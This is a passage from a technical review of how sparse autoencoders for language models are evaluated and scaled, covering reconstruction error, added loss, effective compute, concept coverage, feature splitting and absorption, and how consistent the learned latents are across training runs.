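At 16 million latents, further width could gain less than half a point under the Llama law but about ten points under the GPT-4 law. Both laws could be right, since the language models and layers differ. But someone extrapolating from the Llama law would stop adding latents far sooner than someone using the GPT-4 law.

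The Llama ceiling also depends on sparsity, among other things, as Koriagin and colleagues note. In the same study, a JumpReLU SAE with 32,000 latents and an L0 of about 100 explained 76.3% of the variance, slightly more than the supposed maximum for an SAE of any width. The researchers trained each SAE in the grid only once, so it is unknown how much the figures vary between random seeds.

Their main finding was that an SAE could be trained on the same activations repeatedly with little loss of accuracy, as long as there were enough different ones. For training on 1.28 billion tokens in total, an SAE with 16,000 latents needed 20 to 40 million different activations, and one with 128,000 needed 160 to 320 million. Reusing activations reduces storage and runs of the language model, but not the compute for training the SAE itself.

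Zaher and colleagues tested whether a law fitted at one layer applies to others. They fitted curves to all 844 Gemma Scope SAEs for the residual stream, covering every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. At an L0 of 50, OpenAI's joint law has a width exponent of 0.181. The Gemma exponent was within about 0.03 of that value five-sixths of the way through the models, the relative depth at which the OpenAI team had measured GPT-4. It was lower in the middle and final layers, so extra width helped less there. Measures of curvature predicted the exponent well, even for blocks of neighbouring layers left out of the fit.

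Most layers had SAEs of only two widths. Two points aren't enough to distinguish a slow decline in error from a fast decline toward a high floor, so these exponents reflect both the rate of decline and the height of the floor. Zaher and colleagues could estimate a floor at only six layers. Among those, it was higher in layers with more curvature and more dimensions. The amount of training also varied with SAE width.

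*Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds terms to OpenAI's joint formula to account for keeping only the first part of an ordered dictionary. The extended formula closely fits SAEs with 16,000 to 65,000 latents (R² = 0.978). But the fitted floor at an L0 of 32 is about 0.08, compared with 0.20 for GPT-4. Researchers can apparently reuse the formula, but they have to refit it for each model and layer.

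### Why a lower error can mislead

Gao and colleagues themselves object to comparing reconstruction errors across SAE widths, and call fitting a compute law to SAEs "arguably unprincipled". Lower prediction loss directly makes a language model more useful, but people use an SAE for its latents and rarely need its reconstructions. Reconstruction is also easier for a wider SAE, because the same number of active latents can carry more information.

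A wider SAE should reconstruct activations more accurately even if its latents match the model's features no better, because it has more combinations of latents to choose from. With 32 latents active per token, an SAE with 16,384 latents can choose among about 2³³⁰ combinations, so the choice alone can carry about 330 bits of information about each token. With 16.8 million latents, it can carry about 650 bits. Each doubling of the width adds about 32 bits.

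The infinitely wide SAE with a single active latent, mentioned earlier, is the extreme case. Its error of zero and L0 of 1 are the best possible scores, but it explains nothing because it gives each direction its own label without breaking it into parts. "Paris" in a French sentence and "Paris" in an English one would activate two unrelated latents, with no shared latent for the city and none for the language.

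Nobody could build such a dictionary, because covering every direction in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions would take more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ latents, even allowing a normalized error of 0.1. But real SAEs could become somewhat more like it as they widen, and we couldn't tell from the error. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) describes one way this could happen, in which the loss keeps falling as a power law while most new latents divide up features that the SAE already covers. In synthetic data with known features, Korznikov and colleagues found SAEs that had high explained variance but recovered few of the correct features.

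Reconstruction error also gives little weight to rare concepts. Suppose a concept appears on one token in a million, and missing it there adds as much squared error as the trivial copy makes on an average token. Learning the concept perfectly would lower the normalized error by one millionth. If the concept were a sign of deception, its latent could be the most valuable in the dictionary, but the improvement would be too small to distinguish from the variation between training runs.

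The best argument for the measure is that it has worked in practice when researchers kept the rest of the training setup fixed. Templeton and colleagues used the training loss, with a constant sparsity penalty, as what they called a useful but imperfect proxy. They found that dictionaries with a low loss tended to have interpretable latents and fewer dead ones. Gao and colleagues found that wider SAEs, which had lower errors, also generally did better on tests of whether latents match known concepts, whether simple patterns describe when latents activate, and whether latents have narrow effects on the output.

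This evidence supports using reconstruction error to choose between similar training runs, such as two learning rates at the same width and L0. It gives weaker support for comparing SAEs of very different widths. Anthropic's widest SAE had the largest share of dead latents, despite the general tendency Templeton and colleagues describe. The other tests are also proxies, and some may give wider SAEs better scores just because they are wider.

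Even within one recipe, reconstruction can improve while the latents get worse. When Koriagin and colleagues trained SAEs of a fixed width on more varied data, explained variance rose and then levelled off. But in the SAEs with 32,000 and 64,000 latents, feature absorption increased: general latents more often failed to activate on cases where narrower latents activated instead. The changes were small, but reconstruction error alone would not have revealed the increase in absorption.

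## The loss added when a reconstruction replaces the original

Reconstruction error counts a mistake of a given size equally in every direction, whether or not the model's later layers use that direction. Researchers test how much the mistakes matter by replacing the original activations with the SAE's reconstruction as the model runs, then measuring how much worse the model predicts text.

### Swapping in the copy

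The test has four steps:

1. Run the language model on a passage and record the probability it gives to each possible next token.
2. Run the same passage again, but replace every activation vector at one layer with the SAE's copy.
3. Let the remaining layers continue from the copies and produce a second set of predictions.
4. Compare the two sets.

The usual yardstick is cross-entropy loss. For one token, this is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and researchers average it over many tokens. The unit is the nat. If the intact model has a loss of $L_{orig}$ and the model with the copies has a loss of $L_{SAE}$, the added cross-entropy is

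$$\Delta L = L_{SAE} - L_{orig}.$$

An added loss of 0.18 nats means the model typically gives the correct token about 16% less probability than it did with the original, since $e^{-0.18} \approx 0.84$.

Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct token. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole distribution *p* from the intact model with the distribution *q* from the altered one:

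$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v)\,\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}.$$

Suppose the intact model gives three words probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the SAE changes these to 50%, 10% and 40%. If the first word is correct, the added cross-entropy is zero, but the KL divergence is 0.19. The better measure depends on whether such shifts among the wrong answers are behaviour that needs explaining or just noise.

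A third measure, loss recovered, compares the damage from the SAE with the damage from wrecking the layer altogether, usually by setting its activations to zero:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{zero} - L_{SAE}}{L_{zero} - L_{orig}}.$$

The loss recovered score is 1 if the reconstruction adds no loss and 0 if it adds as much loss as replacing the original with zeros. SAEBench includes this score among its metrics.

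### Why loss recovered is usually close to 100%

In an invented example, the loss is 2.0 for the intact model, 12.0 with the layer zeroed and 2.18 with the SAE's reconstruction in its place. The loss recovered is (12.0 − 2.18) / (12.0 − 2.0), or 98.2%, which sounds almost perfect.

The score is high because the baseline is so bad. Guessing uniformly at random among 100,000 tokens would give a loss of only 11.5 nats, so zeroing the residual stream in this example is worse than random guessing. Most of the 10-nat gap between the zeroed model and the intact one comes from easy predictions, such as giving common words like "the" a higher probability. A milder baseline replaces each activation with the average activation. If that gave a loss of 7.0, the same SAE would score 96.4%.

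The choice of baseline affects how good an SAE looks and makes scores from different models or layers hard to compare. For a single layer of a single model, it doesn't change which of two SAEs scores higher, because $L_{zero}$ and $L_{orig}$ are the same for both.

Gao and colleagues ran into this problem with their 16-million-latent SAE for GPT-4. It recovered 98.2% of the loss relative to zeroed activations, a figure they gave in a footnote. They preferred to express the same added loss in terms of the compute needed to train a language model that predicts text as well as GPT-4 does with the SAE inserted, which was 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

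### How to compute effective compute

The conversion uses a scaling law for language models. Suppose a family of models has the loss

$$L(C) = L_\infty + a\,C^{-b},$$

where *C* is training compute as a fraction of what the original model used, and $L_\infty$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. The effective compute is the value of *C* at which this curve reaches $L_{SAE}$:

$$C_{eff} = \left(\frac{L_{orig} - L_\infty}{L_{SAE} - L_\infty}\right)^{1/b}.$$

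The table applies this to the invented model, with an assumed floor of 1.6 and an exponent of 0.15.

| Loss with the SAE | Added loss | Loss recovered | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.02 | 0.02 | 99.8% | 72% |
| 2.05 | 0.05 | 99.5% | 46% |
| 2.18 | 0.18 | 98.2% | 8% |
| 2.50 | 0.50 | 95% | 0.4% |
| 3.00 | 1.00 | 90% | 0.02% |

With an SAE that recovers 90% of the loss, this model predicts text about as well as one trained with a few thousandths of the compute used for the model in the third row. Published scores tend to fall near the top of the scale, where a few tenths of a percentage point can separate a good reconstruction from a poor one.

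Effective compute depends on a curve that is hard to estimate. In this example, the SAE in the third row would have an effective compute of 13% if the floor were 1.5 instead of 1.6, and 4% if it were 1.7. To fit the curve, researchers need smaller models trained on similar data in a similar way, which a developer may have but outsiders often don't. Models trained on far more text than is optimal for their size don't lie on the standard curve, and a chat-tuned model may have no suitable curve.

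A GPT-4 with 10% effective compute matches a smaller model in average loss, but it may be better than that model at some things and worse at others. The figure also doesn't mean that GPT-4 has lost 90% of its features.

### The 2024 exchange over hidden damage

In 2024 the interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq argued that people outside the field didn't realise how badly SAEs reproduced their models' behaviour, partly because of how papers reported it. He estimated that a model with one of the best SAEs of the time inserted usually predicted text only as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. The best result he knew of was OpenAI's, at 10% of the compute.

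Bushnaq mainly objected to linear scales. Going from a loss of 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than going from 4.5 to 5.0, because the last few tenths of a nat are the hardest to gain. An SAE could miss half of a model's features, or even 90%, and add only a fraction of a nat to the loss. He considered "loss recovered" the worst of these scales, since readers can't convert it back without knowing the original loss and the baseline, which papers didn't always give.

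Leo Gao, the OpenAI paper's lead author, largely agreed and also favoured effective compute. But he wanted a second axis for explainability, so that progress would mean both better reconstruction and descriptions that accurately predict when latents activate. Bushnaq had already pointed out that good reconstruction isn't enough, since the model's own coordinates "reconstruct" every activation perfectly.

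Neel Nanda, who co-authored both Gemma Scope papers, accepted the point about damage but thought the right scaling curve was usually too hard to find. He normally used the plain change in cross-entropy. He guessed that SAEs could be useful despite a large drop in effective compute, and wanted to judge them by how much they helped with practical tasks.

The three disagreed more about how much the added loss matters than about its size. A large unexplained remainder is a serious failure for someone who wants to explain everything a model does, but it may not matter to someone looking for one useful clue, provided the clue is not in the remainder.

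### Newer SAEs, and several at once

More recent papers tend to report added loss directly. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on the middle layers of several open models, with an L0 of 64 and four times as many latents as activation dimensions. Inserting an SAE added about 0.08 to 0.24 nats of loss across nine models, including 0.080 for Gemma-2-9B, 0.089 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.115 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.238 for Pythia-6.9B. The correct token typically loses about 8% of its probability at the low end of this range and about 21% at the high end.

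These small dictionaries were trained on only 5 million different activations, so their results aren't the best achievable. We also can't rank them against OpenAI's SAE, because they have no effective compute figure and the models and texts differ. OpenAI's figure is for a single SAE, so it doesn't show how quickly effective compute rises with width.

Some of the added loss arises because the model's later layers were not trained on the SAE's reconstructions. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) left the SAE unchanged and fine-tuned the language model around it, using a small number of extra parameters. For single SAEs from Gemma Scope, this closed 30% to 55% of the gap in loss, leaving 0.01 to 0.17 nats of added loss. However, the SAE then describes a slightly different model from the one researchers set out to understand.

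The added loss is much larger when researchers insert SAEs at several layers at once, as they might when tracing how latents in one layer affect latents in the next. Each later SAE reconstructs activations that earlier ones have already distorted. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B had a loss of 3.55 nats with three SAEs and 7.83 with seven, while random guessing among its roughly 128,000 tokens would give 11.8. Fine-tuning repaired much of the damage, reducing the losses to 2.45 and 2.78, but without it the seven SAEs together preserved little of the original model's behaviour. Good scores for individual layers therefore don't show that a chain of SAEs represents a computation faithfully.

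### When added loss and reconstruction error part

Gao and colleagues found a clean power law between reconstruction error and both added cross-entropy and KL divergence when L0 was fixed. Widening the dictionary without changing anything else should therefore reduce the damage to predictions as predictably as it reduces the error, and if returns diminish on one measure, they will also diminish on the other.

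The relationship between reconstruction error and added loss changes when something other than width varies. At the same reconstruction error, TopK SAEs added less loss than SAEs with other activation functions. When Gao and colleagues let a trained TopK SAE use many more latents than in training, its reconstruction error rose sharply, but the language model's predictions worsened less.

Sparsity can also affect explained variance and added loss differently. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B with target L0 values of 80 and 160. Averaged over layers, the higher L0 barely changed explained variance but generally reduced the added loss. The SAE's position in the model matters too. McDougall and colleagues found that SAEs on the residual stream consistently added more loss than SAEs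 on the outputs of individual sublayers, though both left a similar share of variance unexplained. This makes sense because an error in one sublayer's output leaves the rest of the stream intact, whereas an SAE on the residual stream replaces everything the earlier layers have passed on.

A little calculus shows why the measures can diverge. If the SAE's error is $\delta = \hat{x} - x$, then for small errors

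$$\Delta L \approx g^{\top}\delta,$$

where *g* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation. Reconstruction error depends on the length of δ, while added loss depends on how far δ points in directions that change the prediction. A large error in a direction the later layers ignore does no harm, and a small one in a sensitive direction can do a lot.

Explained variance is especially misleading when one direction dominates the activations. In many models, a few coordinates take enormous values on certain tokens, such as the first token in GPT-2 small. Delisle and Tan found that up to 99.9% of the variance can then lie along a single direction. An SAE that copies that direction perfectly but misses a third of the remaining variance leaves only about 0.03% of the total unexplained. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance overall but missed 33% of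 the variance outside the dominant direction. Removing that direction before training and adding it back to the SAE's output reduced the added loss by up to 44% at the same L0.

The same effect can make a larger language model look easier to explain than it is. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, a research log from 2026, compares SAEs for two small Pythia models at an L0 of 8. Explained variance was 81% for the 70-million-parameter model and 96% for the 410-million-parameter one, but the SAE raised the smaller model's loss by 66% and the larger one's by 76%. The uncertainty ranges overlapped, and the SAEs had trained on only 10 million tokens. In a later check at an L0 of 32 with ten times as many tokens, the loss rose by 10% for the smaller model and 8% for the larger one, so poor training probably caused at least part of the original pattern.

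Researchers can also train SAEs to preserve the model's predictions. McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned a few of their SAEs on a mixture of reconstruction error and KL divergence, hoping to get latents that matter to the model's output. These SAEs should have a lower added loss, but added loss is no longer an independent check on them because their training targeted the predictions.

### What the average leaves out

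Added loss is an average over ordinary text, and like reconstruction error it gives very little weight to rare concepts. Suppose a concept related to deception appears once in 100 million tokens, and an SAE misses it completely. Suppose also that the effect there is drastic, with the probability of the correct token falling from 90% to 0.004%. That adds 10 nats on one token. The average rises by

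$$\frac{10}{100{,}000{,}000} = 10^{-7}\ \text{nats}.$$

In the earlier example, this would raise the added loss from 0.18 to 0.1800001. Loss recovered would fall by a millionth of a percentage point, and effective compute by about one part in a million.

Nobody would detect such a change in practice. McDougall and colleagues evaluated their SAEs on 2,048 passages of 1,024 tokens, and a sample of that size (about 2.1 million tokens) has a 98% chance of not containing the concept. Sampling noise could also hide the change. If the added loss per token has a standard deviation of 1 nat, its average over 2.1 million independent tokens has a standard error of about 0.0007 nats, thousands of times larger than the effect.

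If an SAE missed a million concepts like this one, each on different tokens, the omissions would together affect 1% of tokens and add 0.1 nats to the average loss. But small reconstruction errors on common words could add the same amount. An auditor couldn't tell from the average alone whether the added loss comes from harmless imprecision or from a million missing concepts, some of them important for safety.

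Making an SAE wider may not fix the omissions that matter, either. Engels and colleagues found that larger and smaller SAEs mostly reconstruct the same passages poorly. The average error can therefore fall while errors persist on the same difficult tokens, some of which could be the ones an auditor cares about.

One remedy is to measure added loss on text that shows the behaviour of interest. If an SAE added 10 nats at the crucial token in a thousand passages where a model deceives someone, the error would be easy to detect. Researchers can do this only for behaviour they already know how to elicit or recognise, and low added loss would show only that the reconstruction preserves the model's predictions on that text. The information could still be spread over dozens of latents that nobody can interpret.

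## How many of a model's concepts a larger dictionary finds

A rare concept barely affects averages over ordinary text. A more direct way to judge a dictionary is to list concepts that the language model clearly knows and check whether each has a latent. By this test, wider dictionaries cover more concepts, but rarer concepts take more compute to cover, and many of the extra latents don't represent new concepts.

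### Which concepts get a latent

Templeton and colleagues ran this check on their three SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet. They gave the model a short prompt that named a concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and noted the five latents that activated most strongly on the last token. Claude described what each latent responds to, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept. For example, "mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" would fail, but "mid-20th century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" would just pass.

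Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the largest SAE, with 34 million latents, had latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. The SAE's reconstruction of the activations may still represent the others, because several broad latents can together identify one place. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would be enough to identify New York City, though someone searching the dictionary would not find a latent for the city itself.

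The test could undercount or overcount the concepts a dictionary finds. It considers only five latents on a single token, so it could miss a latent that activates more weakly or on an earlier word. It also accepts a latent for part of a concept, so a latent for one neighbourhood could count as covering a whole borough.

To see what determines coverage, Templeton and colleagues looked for latents representing 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. They chose concepts with unambiguous one-word names and counted how often each name appeared in text similar to the SAEs' training data. The SAEs almost always had a latent for common concepts but seldom for rare ones, and larger SAEs covered rarer concepts.

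In each SAE, a concept had a 50% chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of working latents. The largest SAE had about 12 million working latents, so it had roughly even odds of covering a concept that appears once in 12 million tokens. When the researchers rescaled the frequencies by the number of working latents, the curves showing a concept's chance of having a latent at each frequency nearly coincided for all three SAEs. They concluded that finding a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would require a dictionary with around a billion working latents.

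Word counts only roughly measure how common a concept is, because a word like "lead" can be a verb or a metal. The SAEs' training text also closely resembled Claude's, so we can't tell whether rare concepts lack latents because Claude represents them weakly or because they seldom appeared in the SAEs' training text. If the second explanation is right, training on text rich in a particular concept could produce a latent for it with much less compute than widening the whole dictionary.

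### What a ten times rarer concept would cost

These results allow a rough estimate of the compute needed to cover rarer concepts. The estimate is idealized because it combines findings from two language models and assumes that each concept takes exactly one latent.

Suppose concept frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which the *n*th most common concept has a frequency proportional to 1/*n*. If an SAE covers concepts in order of frequency, *n* latents reach down to a frequency proportional to 1/*n*, so a concept ten times rarer needs ten times the latents. By the GPT-4 trend that Gao and colleagues measured, in which training tokens grow as width to the power 0.65, ten times the width takes about 4.5 times the tokens. Compute therefore grows by a factor of

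$$10 \times 10^{0.65} = 10^{1.65} \approx 45.$$

| Rarity of the concept | Latents | Training tokens | Compute | Times the SAE sees the concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1× | 1× | 1× | 100% |
| 10× rarer | 10× | 4.5× | 45× | 45% |
| 100× rarer | 100× | 20× | 2,000× | 20% |
| 1,000× rarer | 1,000× | 89× | 89,000× | 9% |

By this estimate, moving from once in 12 million tokens to once in a billion would take about 1,500 times the compute.

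The weakest assumption is that training text can grow more slowly than concepts get rarer. The SAE then sees each newly covered concept fewer times, as the last column shows. Gao and colleagues expect the 0.65 trend to break eventually for a similar reason. If an SAE has to see a concept a fixed number of times to learn it, as Templeton and colleagues suggest, the tokens must grow in proportion to the latents, and each tenfold step in rarity would multiply the compute by 100 instead of 45.

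Latents also appear to need more training data to stabilize than reconstruction does. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs for Gemma-2-2B trained on small samples with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, a BatchTopK SAE came close to the reference on loss recovered, but only 2% of its latents closely matched a latent in the reference. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. The exponent of 0.65 describes when reconstruction error stops improving, so it could understate the data needed for reliable latents.

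The answer also depends on Zipf's law, under which finding a concept ten times rarer takes ten times the latents. If the frequency of the *n*th concept instead fell as *n*^−1.5, finding such a concept would take only 4.6 times the latents and 13 times the compute. If it fell as *n*^−0.75, it would take about 22 times the latents and 160 times the compute. Anthropic's 50% threshold supports the tenfold increase in latents, but only up to about 12 million working latents.

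Even counting working latents gets harder at this scale, because a latent that perfectly detects a concept appearing once in a billion tokens would look dead in 99% of 10-million-token samples, where the concept never appears.

### Feature splitting and absorption

Wider SAEs often use several latents for something that a narrower SAE covers with one. Researchers call this feature splitting. The smallest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet had one latent for San Francisco, the middle one had two in its place, and the largest had eleven, each for something more specific. In the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied, a latent for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, split into separate latents for letters, digits and encoded text.

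The additional San Francisco latents may be useful to someone interested in the city's neighbourhoods, but they don't add ten wholly new concepts, because the smaller dictionary already covered the city. The group of earthquake latents that Templeton and colleagues found in the two larger SAEs is a clearer gain in coverage, because the smallest SAE had nothing similar nearby.

Other new latents only combine old ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) illustrates this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE could have six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and would need two of them to represent a blue square. A larger SAE could have nine latents, one for each combination, and would need only one. The larger SAE's activations are sparser, but it contains no new concept and has no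 latent for "blue".

In feature absorption, a general latent fails to activate on some cases it should cover, and a more specific latent activates instead. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, give the example of one latent for words starting with L and another for the word "lion". Both should activate on "lion", but if the "lion" latent's direction includes some of the "starts with L" direction, the SAE can reconstruct the token with one active latent instead of two. Training favours this because it makes the SAE sparser. A researcher who used the general latent to find words starting with L would then miss "lion".

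*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* gives a measured example using SAEs for an embedding model, which turns a whole text into a single vector. The table shows how often three latents activate on inputs that begin with different pairs of letters.

| Latent | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Starts with a", in an SAE with 512 latents | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| "Starts with a", in an SAE with 2,048 latents | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
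| "Starts with ab", in the same SAE with 2,048 latents | 0% | 87% | 0% | 0% |

The smaller SAE has one general latent that works for nearly every input. The larger one also has a specialized latent for "ab", whose direction mixes a large share of "ab" with a smaller share of "a". Its general latent misses three quarters of the "ab" inputs. The general latent recovers in much wider SAEs. The decline also disappears when the narrower SAEs have as many active latents as the widest ones, so the cause may be too strict a limit on L0 rather than the width.

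Splitting and combination make the number of latents exceed the number of concepts. Absorption leaves the count unchanged but creates gaps in what a latent covers. Anthropic's borough test would not reveal these gaps, because it checks only whether a suitable latent exists, not whether it activates every time the concept appears. An auditor could find a latent for deception, confirm that it responds to several examples, and still miss the kinds of deception that activate narrower latents instead.

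### Concepts that can take any number of latents

Some concepts can be split indefinitely because they vary continuously. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B's activations for ages, temperatures, days and colours form smooth curves and surfaces, which researchers call feature manifolds. An SAE could represent a manifold with a few latents that together span the space containing it, or tile it with latents that each cover a small patch.

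Michaud and colleagues worked out what tiling could do to coverage. They treat training as a budgeting problem, in which an SAE with *n* latents decides how many latents, $n_i$, to spend on each feature *i*. Feature *i* is present on a fraction $p_i$ of tokens, and its loss when present is $L_i(n_i)$. The model assumes that each latent serves only one feature and that features don't interfere with each other. The best dictionary then minimises

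$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i) \qquad \text{with} \qquad \sum_i n_i = n.$$

If every feature is either present or absent, one latent is enough to represent each feature. The best use of *n* latents is then to cover the *n* most common features, and each additional latent covers a new one.

The loss on a surface can keep falling as it gets more latents, for example as $n_i^{-\beta}$ for $n_i$ latents, so another latent for a surface can lower the average loss more than a latent for a new concept. Suppose β is 0.05 and the surface is present on 10% of tokens. A second latent for the surface lowers the average loss by 0.1 × (1 − 2^−0.05), or about 0.0034, while a latent for a new concept that appears on one token in a thousand lowers it by at most 0.001. Even the hundredth surface latent lowers the loss by about as much as covering a new concept that appears once in 25,000 tokens.

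What happens as the dictionary grows depends on how quickly concepts get rarer. Michaud and colleagues assume that $p_i$ is proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. If α is less than β, the gains from tiling run out quickly enough that the number of features found grows in proportion to width. If α is greater than β, the number grows only as

$$n^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)},$$

so the share of latents that find something new tends to zero. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, ten times the latents find only about five times the features.

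In their simulation, only the most common feature was a surface. Each of the others needed one latent, and α was 0.5. When β was much smaller than α, an SAE with 100 million latents found only about 3 million features and used the other 97 million latents on the surface.

Setting β to 0.05 gives this result. Measured in units of the surface's frequency, the 97-millionth latent on the surface lowers the loss by 0.05 × (9.7 × 10⁷)^−1.05, which is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. Covering the 3-millionth feature lowers it by (3 × 10⁶)^−1.5, also about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. At that point, the SAE gains equally from either use of a latent. The loss continues to fall smoothly, so researchers would not be able to tell from the training curve that coverage had slowed.

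Michaud and colleagues couldn't determine whether real SAEs behave this way. When they trained SAEs on points from hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions, adding latents kept reducing the loss, up to at least 10,000 latents, and β was about 0.05. But real features also vary in strength. When the researchers let the points vary in distance from the centre, the loss stopped improving after about two latents per dimension. They think this is probably the strongest argument against the worrying scenario.

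They also looked for signs of tiling in Gemma Scope. Latents that tile a small surface should point in almost the same direction as their neighbours, but few latents did. In some SAEs, between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97. In the one SAE they examined closely, though, each of these neighbours was dead, so the pairs weren't examples of tiling.

Their estimate of α is less useful. They sorted the latents of Gemma Scope SAEs by how often they activate, found that frequency falls with a slope between −0.57 and −0.74, and inferred an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But their formula makes the slope equal to −(1 + α), which would put α between −0.43 and −0.26. Those values are below any positive β, which would mean coverage keeps up with width. Neither estimate is reliable, because splitting and absorption change how often latents activate.

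More recent evidence suggests that some tiling occurs. Bhalla and colleagues found that SAEs mix the two solutions, dividing some parts of a surface more finely than necessary and covering other parts with several redundant latents. SAEs therefore waste some latents on continuous concepts. The worrying scenario also requires that waste to keep growing as dictionaries widen.

### Whether two training runs find the same latents

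If SAEs recovered a fixed list of concepts, two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points should find mostly the same ones. Paulo and Belrose tested this by finding the best one-to-one matching between the latents of two such SAEs. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They found that 42% of latents were shared in SAEs with 32,768 latents for Pythia-160M, and 30% in SAEs with 131,072 latents for Llama 3 8B. On Pythia, the shared fraction fell as SAEs got wider and rose with longer training.

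Training more SAEs helped less than one might expect. About 35% of latents were missing from all eight other runs, whereas only about 1% would be missing if every latent had an independent 42% chance of turning up in any other run. Evidently, some latents turn up in nearly every run and others in almost none.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, observed this split directly by training 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations. They compared only decoder directions, with the same cutoff of 0.7. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. This unstable group shrank with more training at first, but levelled off at about 8% by 10 billion tokens.

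A latent without a match may be one that the other training run missed. One of Paulo and Belrose's unmatched latents responded to abbreviated country names in United States Supreme Court citations, and its description predicted its activity well. Its nearest partner in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words, often in foreign languages. Someone who had trained only the other SAE might not have found the citation latent.

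In other cases, both runs may capture the same information but divide it differently. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents from different runs tend to lie in the same lower-dimensional part of the activation space, though their directions within it seem to differ from run to run. Removing unstable latents did little harm to the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many to make up for their lower activity. Many of these latents responded to fragments of words, punctuation or capital letters. But low average harm is only weak evidence that rare concepts are unaffected, for the same reason that low added loss is.

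Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic. *Position* argues that researchers should report agreement between runs as a standard measure, and it reports a score of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M. This score is the average similarity between matched decoder directions, so it can't be compared directly with the 42% of latents that Paulo and Belrose counted as shared. Song and colleagues also used SAEs half as wide, on a different part of the model, and chose the training settings that gave the most agreement. About 83% of their matched pairs had a similarity above 0.58, and a language model rated the descriptions of 20 such pairs 8.3 out of 10 on average for closeness in meaning.

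The studies disagree about which type of SAE is most consistent. Song and colleagues found TopK and BatchTopK the most consistent, whereas the other two teams found the original ReLU design more consistent. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments, 81% of latents were stable with ReLU and 52% with TopK at similar sparsity, but the ReLU SAEs explained less of the variance (83% against 89%). ReLU SAEs may therefore gain part of their stability by sacrificing accuracy.

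Agreement between training runs also depends on how common the concept is. In Song and colleagues' SAEs, the average similarity was 0.96 for the most active latents but only 0.51 for those that activated at most 2.4 times per million tokens. The London boroughs and the once-in-a-billion concepts are rare, so a single training run is least reliable for the concepts that people would enlarge a dictionary to find. Even runs that agree could miss the same concept.

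Comparisons within Gemma Scope can't settle the matter. Its developers told Paulo and Belrose that they started every SAE from the same random seed, which may make the SAEs more alike than SAEs started from different seeds would be.

### The search for canonical units

Counting a model's concepts makes sense only if there is a right way to divide them up. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit can be broken down further). They tested whether larger SAEs come closer to such a set, using SAEs for GPT-2 small with 768 to 98,304 latents and two from Gemma Scope.

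Their first method, stitching, moves latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If an added latent improves the reconstruction, it carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it makes the reconstruction worse, the smaller SAE already represented that information, and the new latent can replace the old ones. They found both kinds, so the smaller SAEs were incomplete, and the larger ones used part of their extra width to repackage information the smaller ones already had. Some latents in the larger SAEs resembled several latents in the smaller one, as "blue square" resembles both "blue" and "square".

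For the second test, Leask and colleagues trained another SAE on the decoder directions of the first, to see whether latents were made of simpler parts. A latent for Einstein broke down into parts for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. These parts often resembled latents from smaller SAEs. They concluded that training ever larger SAEs is unlikely to produce canonical units, and advise trying several widths for each task. Paulo and Belrose go further, saying that SAEs seem to diverge as they get larger.

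*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. If a model has atomic features, the theory predicts that larger SAEs recover more of them, starting with the most common, so latents from small SAEs should reappear in larger ones. In experiments on two embedding models, about 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a close match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 latents. Pairs of SAEs trained on different collections of text still shared 26% to 59% of their directions.

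The two accounts differ on which SAE has the simpler units. Leask and colleagues break the latents of large SAEs into parts that resemble those of small ones, whereas *A Testable Theory* breaks the latents of small SAEs into parts that resemble those of large ones. For example, one latent from the 4,096-latent SAE responds to mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the Transformers films, and the largest SAE has separate latents for these. The separate latents seem closer to atomic units. The analysis can't show that they are atomic, because it uses the largest SAE's latents as stand-ins for the true atoms.

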